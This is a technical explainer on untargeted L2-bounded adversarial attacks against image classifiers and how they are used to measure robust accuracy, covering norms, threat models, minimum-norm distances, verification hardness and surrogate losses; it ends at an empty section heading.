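# Untargeted L2-bounded adversarial examples: the attack and its use in measuring classifier robustness

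## Classifiers, distances and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier labels it wrongly. The input is usually a photograph. For example, an attacker might take a photograph that a neural network labels "cat" and shift its pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, so that the network labels it "dog". An untargeted attack succeeds if the new label is any wrong one, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance.

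A common way to define a "slight" change is to cap its Euclidean length, also known as its L2 norm. The cap is called the radius, ε. The attack can then be used to measure robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the radius. Researchers can't try every change, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This count can be too high, because a better search might have found changes that cause errors on some of those images, but it can't be too low.

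### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing each number by 255 and joining the rows end to end turns the image into a vector $x$ whose entries lie between 0 and 1. A grey image has one entry per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), so a colour image of $h$ by $w$ pixels has $3hw$ entries.

Three datasets supply most of the images in this literature:

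- MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe, holds handwritten digits as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels (784 entries), 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky built with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 entries) in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing.
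- ImageNet, in the competition version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document, has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so robustness experiments use the validation images, often cropped to 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 entries).

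The classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns a label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, split it into stages. All the layers of the network but the last turn $x$ into a vector $Z(x)$ with one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. The last layer, the softmax, turns logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, by the rule

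$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}.$$

The label is the class with the largest value. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and −1. The softmax gives about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and the label is "cat". The softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the logits alone determine the label. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others, here 1, and an untargeted attack has to push it below zero. The network's parameters are fixed after training, and the attacker varies only $x$.

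### The gradient with respect to the input

The label rarely shows the attacker whether a small change to the image helped, because it stays constant until it flips. The logits do respond to small changes, and their derivatives measure how fast. Training also uses derivatives. An algorithm called backpropagation applies the chain rule backward through the layers to compute how a loss changes with each parameter. Continuing the backward pass to the image gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The vector of these derivatives is the input gradient.

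*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains the input gradient by starting from a linear score, $S(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the weight $w_i$ is how much the score changes per unit of change in entry $i$. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the input gradient at $x_0$. Large entries mark the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. The paper computes the gradient in a single backward pass and uses these entries to locate the object in the image. An attacker can use the same gradient to choose which pixels to change, in which direction, and by how much.

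*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that a model needs neither depth nor strong non-linearity to have adversarial examples, because small changes to many input entries can add up to a large change in its score. Suppose a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, and every entry moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by $\epsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to the number of entries. In the paper's experiment, a logistic regression told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Moving each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error to 99%, although the digits stayed readable.

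The same calculation works for a cap on Euclidean length. If the change may have length up to ε, the best direction is along $w$, and the score moves by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, which is at least $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. A random direction of the same length moves it by only about $\epsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. Since $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, a change along $w$ moves a linear score about 55 or 388 times as far as a typical random change. For a real network, the linear approximation holds only near the starting image, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each.

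### Four ways to measure a change

The altered image is $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change. A toy example with four entries is $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$.

- The L0 norm counts the non-zero entries: 2.
- The L1 norm adds up their absolute values: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares: $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$.
- The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value: 0.4.

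L1, L2 and L∞ belong to one family, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with L∞ as the limit for large $p$. L0 is not a true norm, because doubling a vector leaves its number of nonzero entries unchanged. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels instead of altered entries. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that the changes become increasingly dense from L0 to L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. L∞ measures only the largest change, so once one entry has changed by the limit, an attacker can change all the others by as much without increasing the norm. L2 depends on the sum of squared changes, so one large change increases it more than many small changes with the same total, but the attacker can combine large and small changes.

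What does a length of 0.5 look like? It is the L2 radius for CIFAR-10 that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the field's public leaderboard, adopted from earlier work. An attacker who spends it equally on $k$ of the 3,072 entries can move each by $0.5/\sqrt{k}$:

| Entries changed | Change to each, in grey levels (of 255) | L1 norm | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
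| 1 | 127.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 40.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 12.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 3,072 | 2.3 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

The same L2 bound allows a shift of 2.3 grey levels in every colour channel of every pixel, or a shift of half the range in one channel of one pixel. These two changes look nothing alike. How well L2 length matches what people see is a separate problem.

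L2 lengths also can't be compared directly between image sizes. A length of 3.0 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image is six times a length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but spread evenly over 150,528 entries it changes each by about 2.0 grey levels, slightly less than in the table's last row. A length of 0.5 spread the same way would change each entry by a third of a grey level, and the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store is one grey level, or 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues hold that no sensible classifier should react to a change of that size. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. Its input images are 299 by 299 pixels, so such a change has an L2 length of at most about 2.0.

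### Where adversarial examples came from

Attacks on classifiers predate the deep-learning boom. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters with a few well-chosen edits that left the message readable. Lowd and Meek did the same soon after. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that many later papers start the history in 2014.

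Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) took the step to non-linear models in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they posted online four years later. Their classifier outputs one number, positive for "malicious", and their attack follows the gradient to make that number as low as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. The main test was malware in PDF documents. The classifier counted keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, so distance meant the number of additions. Five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear support vector machine almost every time. Neural networks seemed much more robust, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the network's output being nearly flat around many malicious files, so that the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost immediately.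 When they added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, far more attacks succeeded. Researchers have since had to relearn several times that an attack failing because its gradient vanishes is very little evidence of robustness.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and the use of the L2 norm to measure them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in L2 norm, that makes a network assign it a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a deep network, so they used an approximate search. It found a visually close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

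*Intriguing properties of neural networks* reports distortion as the root-mean-square change per entry, which can be converted to L2 length by multiplying by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. For two small networks trained on MNIST, the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy to zero was 0.058 and 0.065, or L2 lengths of roughly 1.6 and 1.8. For AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels per entry.

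Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors on those two MNIST networks. In another test by Szegedy and colleagues, noise ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% right. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit. This is unsurprising, at least for models that behave roughly linearly, because an aligned perturbation changes the output about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much as a random one of the same L2 norm.

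They also found that adversarial examples carry over between models. They trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set and attacked one of them. With the perturbations at their original size, the images fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, little above the 2.4% for noise of similar size. When the perturbations were scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, the images fooled it 43% of the time, against 2.7% for noise.

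### Why the attacker gets to see everything

Computing an input gradient requires the network's parameters. A white-box attack has access to these parameters, while a black-box attack has access to at most the model's outputs. Evaluators give the attack full access to the model, even though many real attackers would have only black-box access.

Security is one reason to assume that the attacker knows the classifier. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system must stay safe even when the enemy knows its design. Secrecy also gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with gradients, and use the resulting examples against the target classifier. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker just 100 sample files, labelled by the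 target classifier, and evasion was only slightly less likely than with full knowledge.

When the aim is to measure robustness rather than to model a particular attacker, the stronger reason to assume a white-box attacker is that robust accuracy is defined by the worst case. Random trials are very unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. A weak attacker can also miss failures, though the problem is less severe. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives this as the reason white-box evaluation became the most common kind, and says that researchers made it practical by routinely releasing their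 models. RobustBench also assumes a fully white-box attacker.

Some evaluations can assume an attacker with less knowledge. Carlini and colleagues accept that a company needs a different evaluation if it wants to know whether spammers can beat a filter they cannot inspect. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that the attacker at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. A defence may also keep a secret, like a cryptographic key, as long as the owner can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each classification qualifies, provided that the attacker knows its distribution. An attacker could use subtraction to recover a single fixed vector added to every output, so that vector would not qualify.

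## The attack objective: any wrong label within a fixed L2 distance

Let $x$ be an image with $n$ entries, all between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its correct label. An untargeted L2 attack with radius ε looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n, \qquad \arg\max_k Z(x+\delta)_k \ne y,$$

where arg max picks the class with the largest logit. The middle condition keeps every entry of the altered image in the valid range, so an attacker can't brighten a pixel that is already fully white.

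*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the smallest adversarial perturbation without limiting pixels to their valid range, while *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) includes that limit. Dropping the limit allows more changes, so the shortest successful one can get shorter but never longer, and the result may not be storable as an image file.

Definitions also differ on whether a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, counts as an error. The formulas below count ties as errors. This makes no practical difference, but it guarantees that a shortest successful change exists whenever any successful change does. If the margin had to be strictly negative, there would often be no shortest successful change, because an attacker could always find a shorter one closer to the boundary between the two labels.

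### A fixed radius or the shortest change

A fixed-radius attack asks whether any successful change fits inside the ball. A minimum-norm attack asks for the length of the shortest one:

$$d(x,y) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n, \quad Z(x+\delta)_y \le \max_{k\ne y} Z(x+\delta)_k.$$

An attack exists at radius ε exactly when $d(x,y) \le \varepsilon$, where $d(x,y)$ is the length of the shortest successful change. If some successful change has length at most ε, then the shortest one does too, so $d(x,y) \le \varepsilon$. Conversely, if $d(x,y) \le \varepsilon$, the shortest successful change lies inside the ball. If no valid image gets a wrong label, $d$ is infinite.

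A solver that can always correctly determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius can also find the distance to the nearest one by binary search, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out. Ten halvings narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested an aircraft collision-avoidance network in this way, though with the L∞ norm. For one input, the results at different radii placed the distance between 0.025 and 0.05.

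Binary search is less reliable with an ordinary attack, because a failure at some radius doesn't prove that the ball contains no adversarial examples. The search returns a radius at which the attack succeeded, but the true minimum may be much smaller.

Running a minimum-norm attack once on each image gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every radius. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues) gives this as the reason to prefer such attacks for evaluation. Measuring accuracy at a single radius can also hide large differences between classifiers. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) describes two hypothetical classifiers that both score 0% at the chosen radius, although one withstands every change just short of that radius and the other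 withstands no change at all.

### Every wrong class is a possible target

An image has a wrong label if its label is class 1, or class 2, and so on through every class except $y$. The set of successful untargeted changes is therefore the union of the sets of successful targeted changes, and the shortest untargeted change is the shortest of all the targeted ones:

$$d(x,y) = \min_{k \ne y} d_k(x),$$

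where $d_k(x)$ is the length of the shortest change that produces label $k$.

A thorough but slow way to carry out an untargeted attack is to run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the closest result. That takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way to do this. They wanted the most accurate attacks, so they ran only targeted ones. Their "best case" figure, for the class that was easiest to reach, corresponds to the untargeted distance. On ImageNet, they reduced the number of runs by targeting 100 randomly chosen classes. These include the nearest class only about one time in ten, though they may include another that is nearly as close.

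The loss of accuracy comes from the search, since the untargeted problem itself includes every wrong label. A single run follows one path, and the class that looks easiest to reach at the start may not be the one that needs the smallest change. Targeted runs can force the search to try other paths. Scionis and colleagues accept any misclassification that a targeted run finds along the way, even if the label is not the target, which makes sense when the goal is to measure untargeted robustness.

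Trying only one target class is riskier, because another wrong class may need a smaller change. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) uses an exact solver to find the smallest change, measured in L1, that makes the network score its second most likely class above the correct one. The solver finds the true minimum for that class, but this is only an upper bound on the minimum for the untargeted problem.

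### The distance for a linear classifier

Linear classifiers show how a lower-ranked class can be the closest, because their distances have an exact formula. Let each logit be $Z(x)_k = w_k^\top x + b_k$, and ignore the pixel range. Let $m_k = Z(x)_y - Z(x)_k$ be the lead of the correct class over class $k$, or the margin against $k$. After a change $\delta$, this lead becomes

$$m_k - (w_k - w_y)^\top \delta.$$

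The attacker needs the second term to be at least $m_k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most $\|w_k - w_y\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, so the change must have length at least

$$\frac{m_k}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2}.$$

A change of exactly this length works if it points along $w_k - w_y$, the direction in which class $k$'s score rises fastest relative to $y$'s. If a third class overtakes both $k$ and $y$, the label is still wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the smallest of these values over all wrong classes as the untargeted distance. The images that the classifier labels $y$ fill a region with flat faces, one for each class that borders it, and the untargeted distance is the distance from $x$ to the nearest face.

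Suppose there are three classes, with logits of 2.0 for the correct class, cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.5 for truck. The margins are 1.0 against dog and 1.5 against truck. Let the input have two entries. Raising the first by one unit raises the dog logit by 1, raising the second by one unit raises the truck logit by 3, and nothing else changes. The weight differences then have norms 1 and 3, and the distances are 1.0/1 = 1.0 for dog and 1.5/3 = 0.5 for truck. An attacker with a radius of 0.6 gets these results:

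| Change | Cat | Dog | Truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | cat |
| 0.6 towards dog | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | cat |
| 0.6 towards truck | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | truck |

An attack aimed at the second-ranked class fails, but the untargeted attack succeeds by reaching the third-ranked class. This can't be predicted from the logits alone, because they give the gap between each class and the top class but not how quickly a change to the input can close it.

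The pixel range can affect whether the attack succeeds. If the second entry were already 0.8, the attacker could raise it by only 0.2, and the truck logit would reach only 1.1, which is not enough to change the label to truck. The attacker would have to change the label to dog instead, which is impossible within a radius of 0.6.

The formula is only a local approximation in a deep network, so DeepFool and several other attacks apply it repeatedly, using gradients in place of weights.

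### What robust accuracy counts

For a test set of $N$ images, robust accuracy at radius ε is the share whose distance exceeds ε:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[d(x_i,y_i) > \varepsilon\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the classifier already mislabels needs no change at all. Its distance is 0, and it counts as a failure at every radius. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy, and as the radius grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay level.

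Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 300 of those. Its estimated robust accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60%. Dividing by 900 would give 67%, because it leaves out the 100 images the classifier mislabeled without an attack.

This way of counting compares the classifier's output with the true label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compare it with the label originally predicted, and define the distance as the length of the shortest change to the image that changes the predicted label, whether or not that label was correct. The two definitions agree on every image that the classifier labels correctly. On a mislabelled image, the true-label distance is 0, while the predicted-label distance is usually positive, and the shortest change might correct the mistake.

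Whether an attack must change the predicted label or only produce a label other than the true one can change published averages a good deal. The *DeepFool* experiments include CaffeNet, an ImageNet network that mislabelled 42.6% of the validation images. Those images contribute positive distances to its average robustness, although under the true-label definition they should contribute zeros. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is a more extreme case. No change to an image alters its label, so the classifier is perfectly robust under the predicted-label definition, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% because only a tenth of the test images show cats.

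The predicted label needs no human annotation, and it suits the question of whether a system's output is stable. Siedel and colleagues use the predicted label for distance and the true label for accuracy in the same paper, so the two figures may treat misclassified images differently. For robust accuracy, the true label is the right reference, because a stable wrong answer shouldn't raise the score.

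### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image within the allowed distance, and anyone can check it by measuring the change and running the classifier once. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because the search may have missed an adversarial example that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Likewise, the length that a minimum-norm attack reports is an upper bound on $d(x,y)$. Running more attacks and keeping the shortest result for each image can lower these bounds but never raise them.

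Published robust accuracy scores tend to fall over time. Pintor and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network whose developers trained it against L2 attacks and reported 67.9% robust accuracy at radius 0.5. In the best later evaluation, the figure was 66.4%.

To learn how far an attack is from the truth, one needs the truth, and for a few small networks Tjeng and colleagues computed it. They compared their exact solver with projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used gradient attack, on MNIST networks of one design, each trained to resist changes of a different size. The radii are in the L∞ norm:

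| L∞ radius | Robust accuracy according to PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly right at the smallest radius but almost ten percentage points too high at the largest. PGD was far more likely to miss adversarial examples when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball. These figures come from one version of PGD and one norm, so they can't be used to correct L2 scores, but they show that the error can be large even on handwritten digits.

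### Why exact answers are out of reach for large networks

The problem is hard to solve exactly because the margin of a deep network is not a convex function of $\delta$. A search that moves downhill can get stuck at a local minimum where the label is still correct, even though the margin is lower and the label is wrong elsewhere in the ball.

Most exact methods apply to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Each ReLU is either on, passing $z$ through unchanged, or off, returning 0. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear, and finding the shortest successful L2 change among inputs that produce those states is a manageable convex problem. But Katz and colleagues note that a naive solver may have to split a network with $n$ ReLUs into $2^n$ cases. For the aircraft networks they studied, which have only 300 ReLUs, that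 is about $10^{90}$ cases.

A cleverer method can skip most cases, but probably not always. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three terms, and a term is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The task is to choose values that make at least one term true in every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$, it computes

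$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these outputs reaches the number of clauses only if the input solves the puzzle. Additional ReLUs rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A method that answered every such question in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would solve 3-SAT equally fast, which is impossible unless P = NP.

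This theorem doesn't strictly cover the L2 attack, because linear constraints can describe an L∞ ball, which is a box, but not an L2 ball, which is round. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that checking whether a network's output stays below a threshold is hard for any input region with an interior, including the part of an L2 ball that lies within the pixel range. This holds even if the network has one hidden layer and one output.

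A small radius doesn't make the check easier in the worst case either. The proof uses networks without bias terms, for which halving the input halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to zero, so a tiny ball around zero is as hard to check as a large one.

Even approximating the minimum distance can be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of the minimum L1 distance to within a factor of about $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that some hard cases do not depend on precisely chosen weights, since they stay hard even after random noise perturbs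 every weight. None of these theorems shows that typical trained networks are hard cases.

The time needed to rule out adversarial examples varies widely. For one input to an aircraft network, Katz and colleagues' solver took 6 seconds at an L∞ radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Those networks have five inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

Tjeng and colleagues went further with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. They describe its output $h$ by a switch $a$, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

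$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u a, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a).$$

With $a = 0$ these constraints force $h = 0$, and with $a = 1$ they force $h = z$. The solver searches the switch settings and discards whole groups when it can prove they contain no solution. A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, for every allowed input needs no switch. The same program can minimise L2 length if the solver can handle a quadratic objective.

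Solving time depends more on how many ReLUs can change state than on the size of the network. One MNIST network had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 of them could change state within an L∞ radius of 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. For a network with the same architecture but different training, 546 ReLUs could change state, and the solver took 136 seconds. For another network, with only 500 ReLUs in total, the solver could not decide about 16% of the test images within the limit of 20 minutes per image.

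The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 images. However, this network had been trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss, and it mislabelled 73% of the images before any attack. Those images needed no search, so the solver had to search for adversarial examples for only about a quarter of the test set.

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that handles L2 distance directly. GeoCert starts in the linear region that contains the image and works outwards, always crossing the nearest unexplored boundary. When that boundary separates two labels, its distance from the image is the exact minimum distance to a wrong label. If time runs out first, the distance explored so far is a proven lower bound on that minimum. The number of regions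 can grow exponentially, so finding the exact minimum is infeasible in the worst case.

Exact solvers continue to improve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that compares verification tools on scalability and speed. For large image classifiers, evaluators still rely on attacks for an upper bound on robust accuracy and on certificates, where available, for a lower bound.

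## Loss functions that stand in for misclassification

Most attacks on large networks follow a gradient, but misclassification has no useful gradient. It is 0 when the predicted label is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary between the two.

Attacks maximise a surrogate loss, a continuous function of the logits that tends to be higher when the predicted label is wrong. Whether an altered image counts as a success still depends only on the predicted label, so a poor surrogate can make the search miss adversarial examples but can't produce false successes.

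### Three losses and their gradients

Let $z_k$ be the logit of class $k$ at the altered image and $p_k$ its softmax probability. All gradients below are with respect to the image.

Cross-entropy is the loss that most developers minimise when they train a classifier. An untargeted attack maximises it:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\, \nabla (z_k - z_y).$$

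Every wrong class contributes a direction, weighted by its current probability.

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner:

$$\max_{k \ne y} z_k - z_y, \qquad \text{with gradient } \nabla(z_c - z_y),$$

where $c$ is the wrong class with the largest logit at that moment. The loss is positive exactly when the label is wrong, but its gradient ignores every wrong class except $c$.

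Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). Let $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)} \ge \dots$ be the logits in descending order. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the label is right. In that phase its gradient is

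$$\frac{1}{z_y - z_{(3)}}\Big[\nabla(z_{(2)} - z_y) + r\,\nabla(z_y - z_{(3)})\Big], \qquad r = \frac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_y - z_{(3)}}.$$

The first term in the bracket is the margin gradient. The second term pushes down the score of the third-ranked class, and it shrinks as the runner-up's score approaches that of the correct class, because $r$ then goes to zero.

The targeted version aims at one wrong class $t$:

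$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{D}, \qquad D = z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big), \qquad \text{with gradient } \frac{1}{D}\Big[\nabla(z_t - z_y) + \frac{z_y - z_t}{D}\,\nabla D\Big].$$

With the untargeted denominator, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal, so the loss would stay at −1 and give no gradient.

### Large logits and vanishing gradients

Take the logits 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and truck, with cat correct, and multiply all three by a constant. No label changes on any image, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. The last three columns show how fast each loss rises per unit of the original dog logit:

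| Logits multiplied by | Probability of "dog" | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 200 | 0.33 |

A small gradient is harmless in itself, because L2 attacks usually rescale the gradient to a fixed length before each step. But a gradient of exactly zero can't be rescaled, so the attack doesn't move. This happens with the last cross-entropy entry, because the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Rounding causes trouble before the gradient gets that small. If the correct class has probability $1 - 10^{-9}$, the computer stores it as 1, and the part of the gradient that lowers the correct logit disappears.

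DLR avoids this problem because multiplying every logit by a constant scales its numerator and denominator equally, so the constant cancels. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, since the loss contains only differences between logits. The margin loss depends on scale, but larger logits make its gradient larger.

Croce and Hein showed this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same network under an L∞ limit and measured robust accuracy of 79.1% with cross-entropy, 45.1% with DLR and 40.1% with the margin loss. DLR was evidently not the best choice for this network, even though rescaling the logits doesn't affect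 it.

Another check is to run the attack with a radius so large that it imposes no limit. Every pixel can then take any value, so the attacker can replace the input with an image from another class, and robust accuracy should be 0%. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports that a cross-entropy attack failed to reach 0% on one network under these conditions, even after extensive tuning, and the study switched to a loss based on the difference of logits.

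### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner compared seven surrogates inside a minimum-norm attack, which minimises the squared length of the change plus a constant $c$ times the surrogate. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 random MNIST instances, with 20 search rounds for $c$ and 10,000 gradient steps per round. The figures below are for a change of variables that keeps every pixel in range automatically. Each cell gives the mean L2 distance of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

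| Surrogate | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| Gap between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Target's shortfall from probability 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
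| Logit margin | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Smoothed logit margin | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |

The first column corresponds to the untargeted case. Attacks using cross-entropy needed perturbations with an L2 norm 25% to 29% larger than those using the logit margin. The low distances for the two probability gaps in the last column are misleading, because those attacks succeeded on less than 20% of instances, presumably the easy ones.

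Carlini and Wagner attribute the gap to the constant $c$. The gradient of a poor surrogate was tiny near the original image, about $2^{-20}$ on average, so the attack needed a huge $c$ to move at all. The gradient was about $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example, where the same $c$ was far too large, so the search reduced the surrogate without keeping the change small.

This explanation fits the cross-entropy of the correct class, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident. It fits the cross-entropy of a target class less well, because that gradient is close to full strength when the target's probability is near zero. The paper's formula doesn't make clear which one the experiment used. In either case, the argument concerns attacks that use a constant to weigh the perturbation's length against the loss. A fixed-radius attack that normalises its gradient has no such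 constant.

### A high loss with the right label

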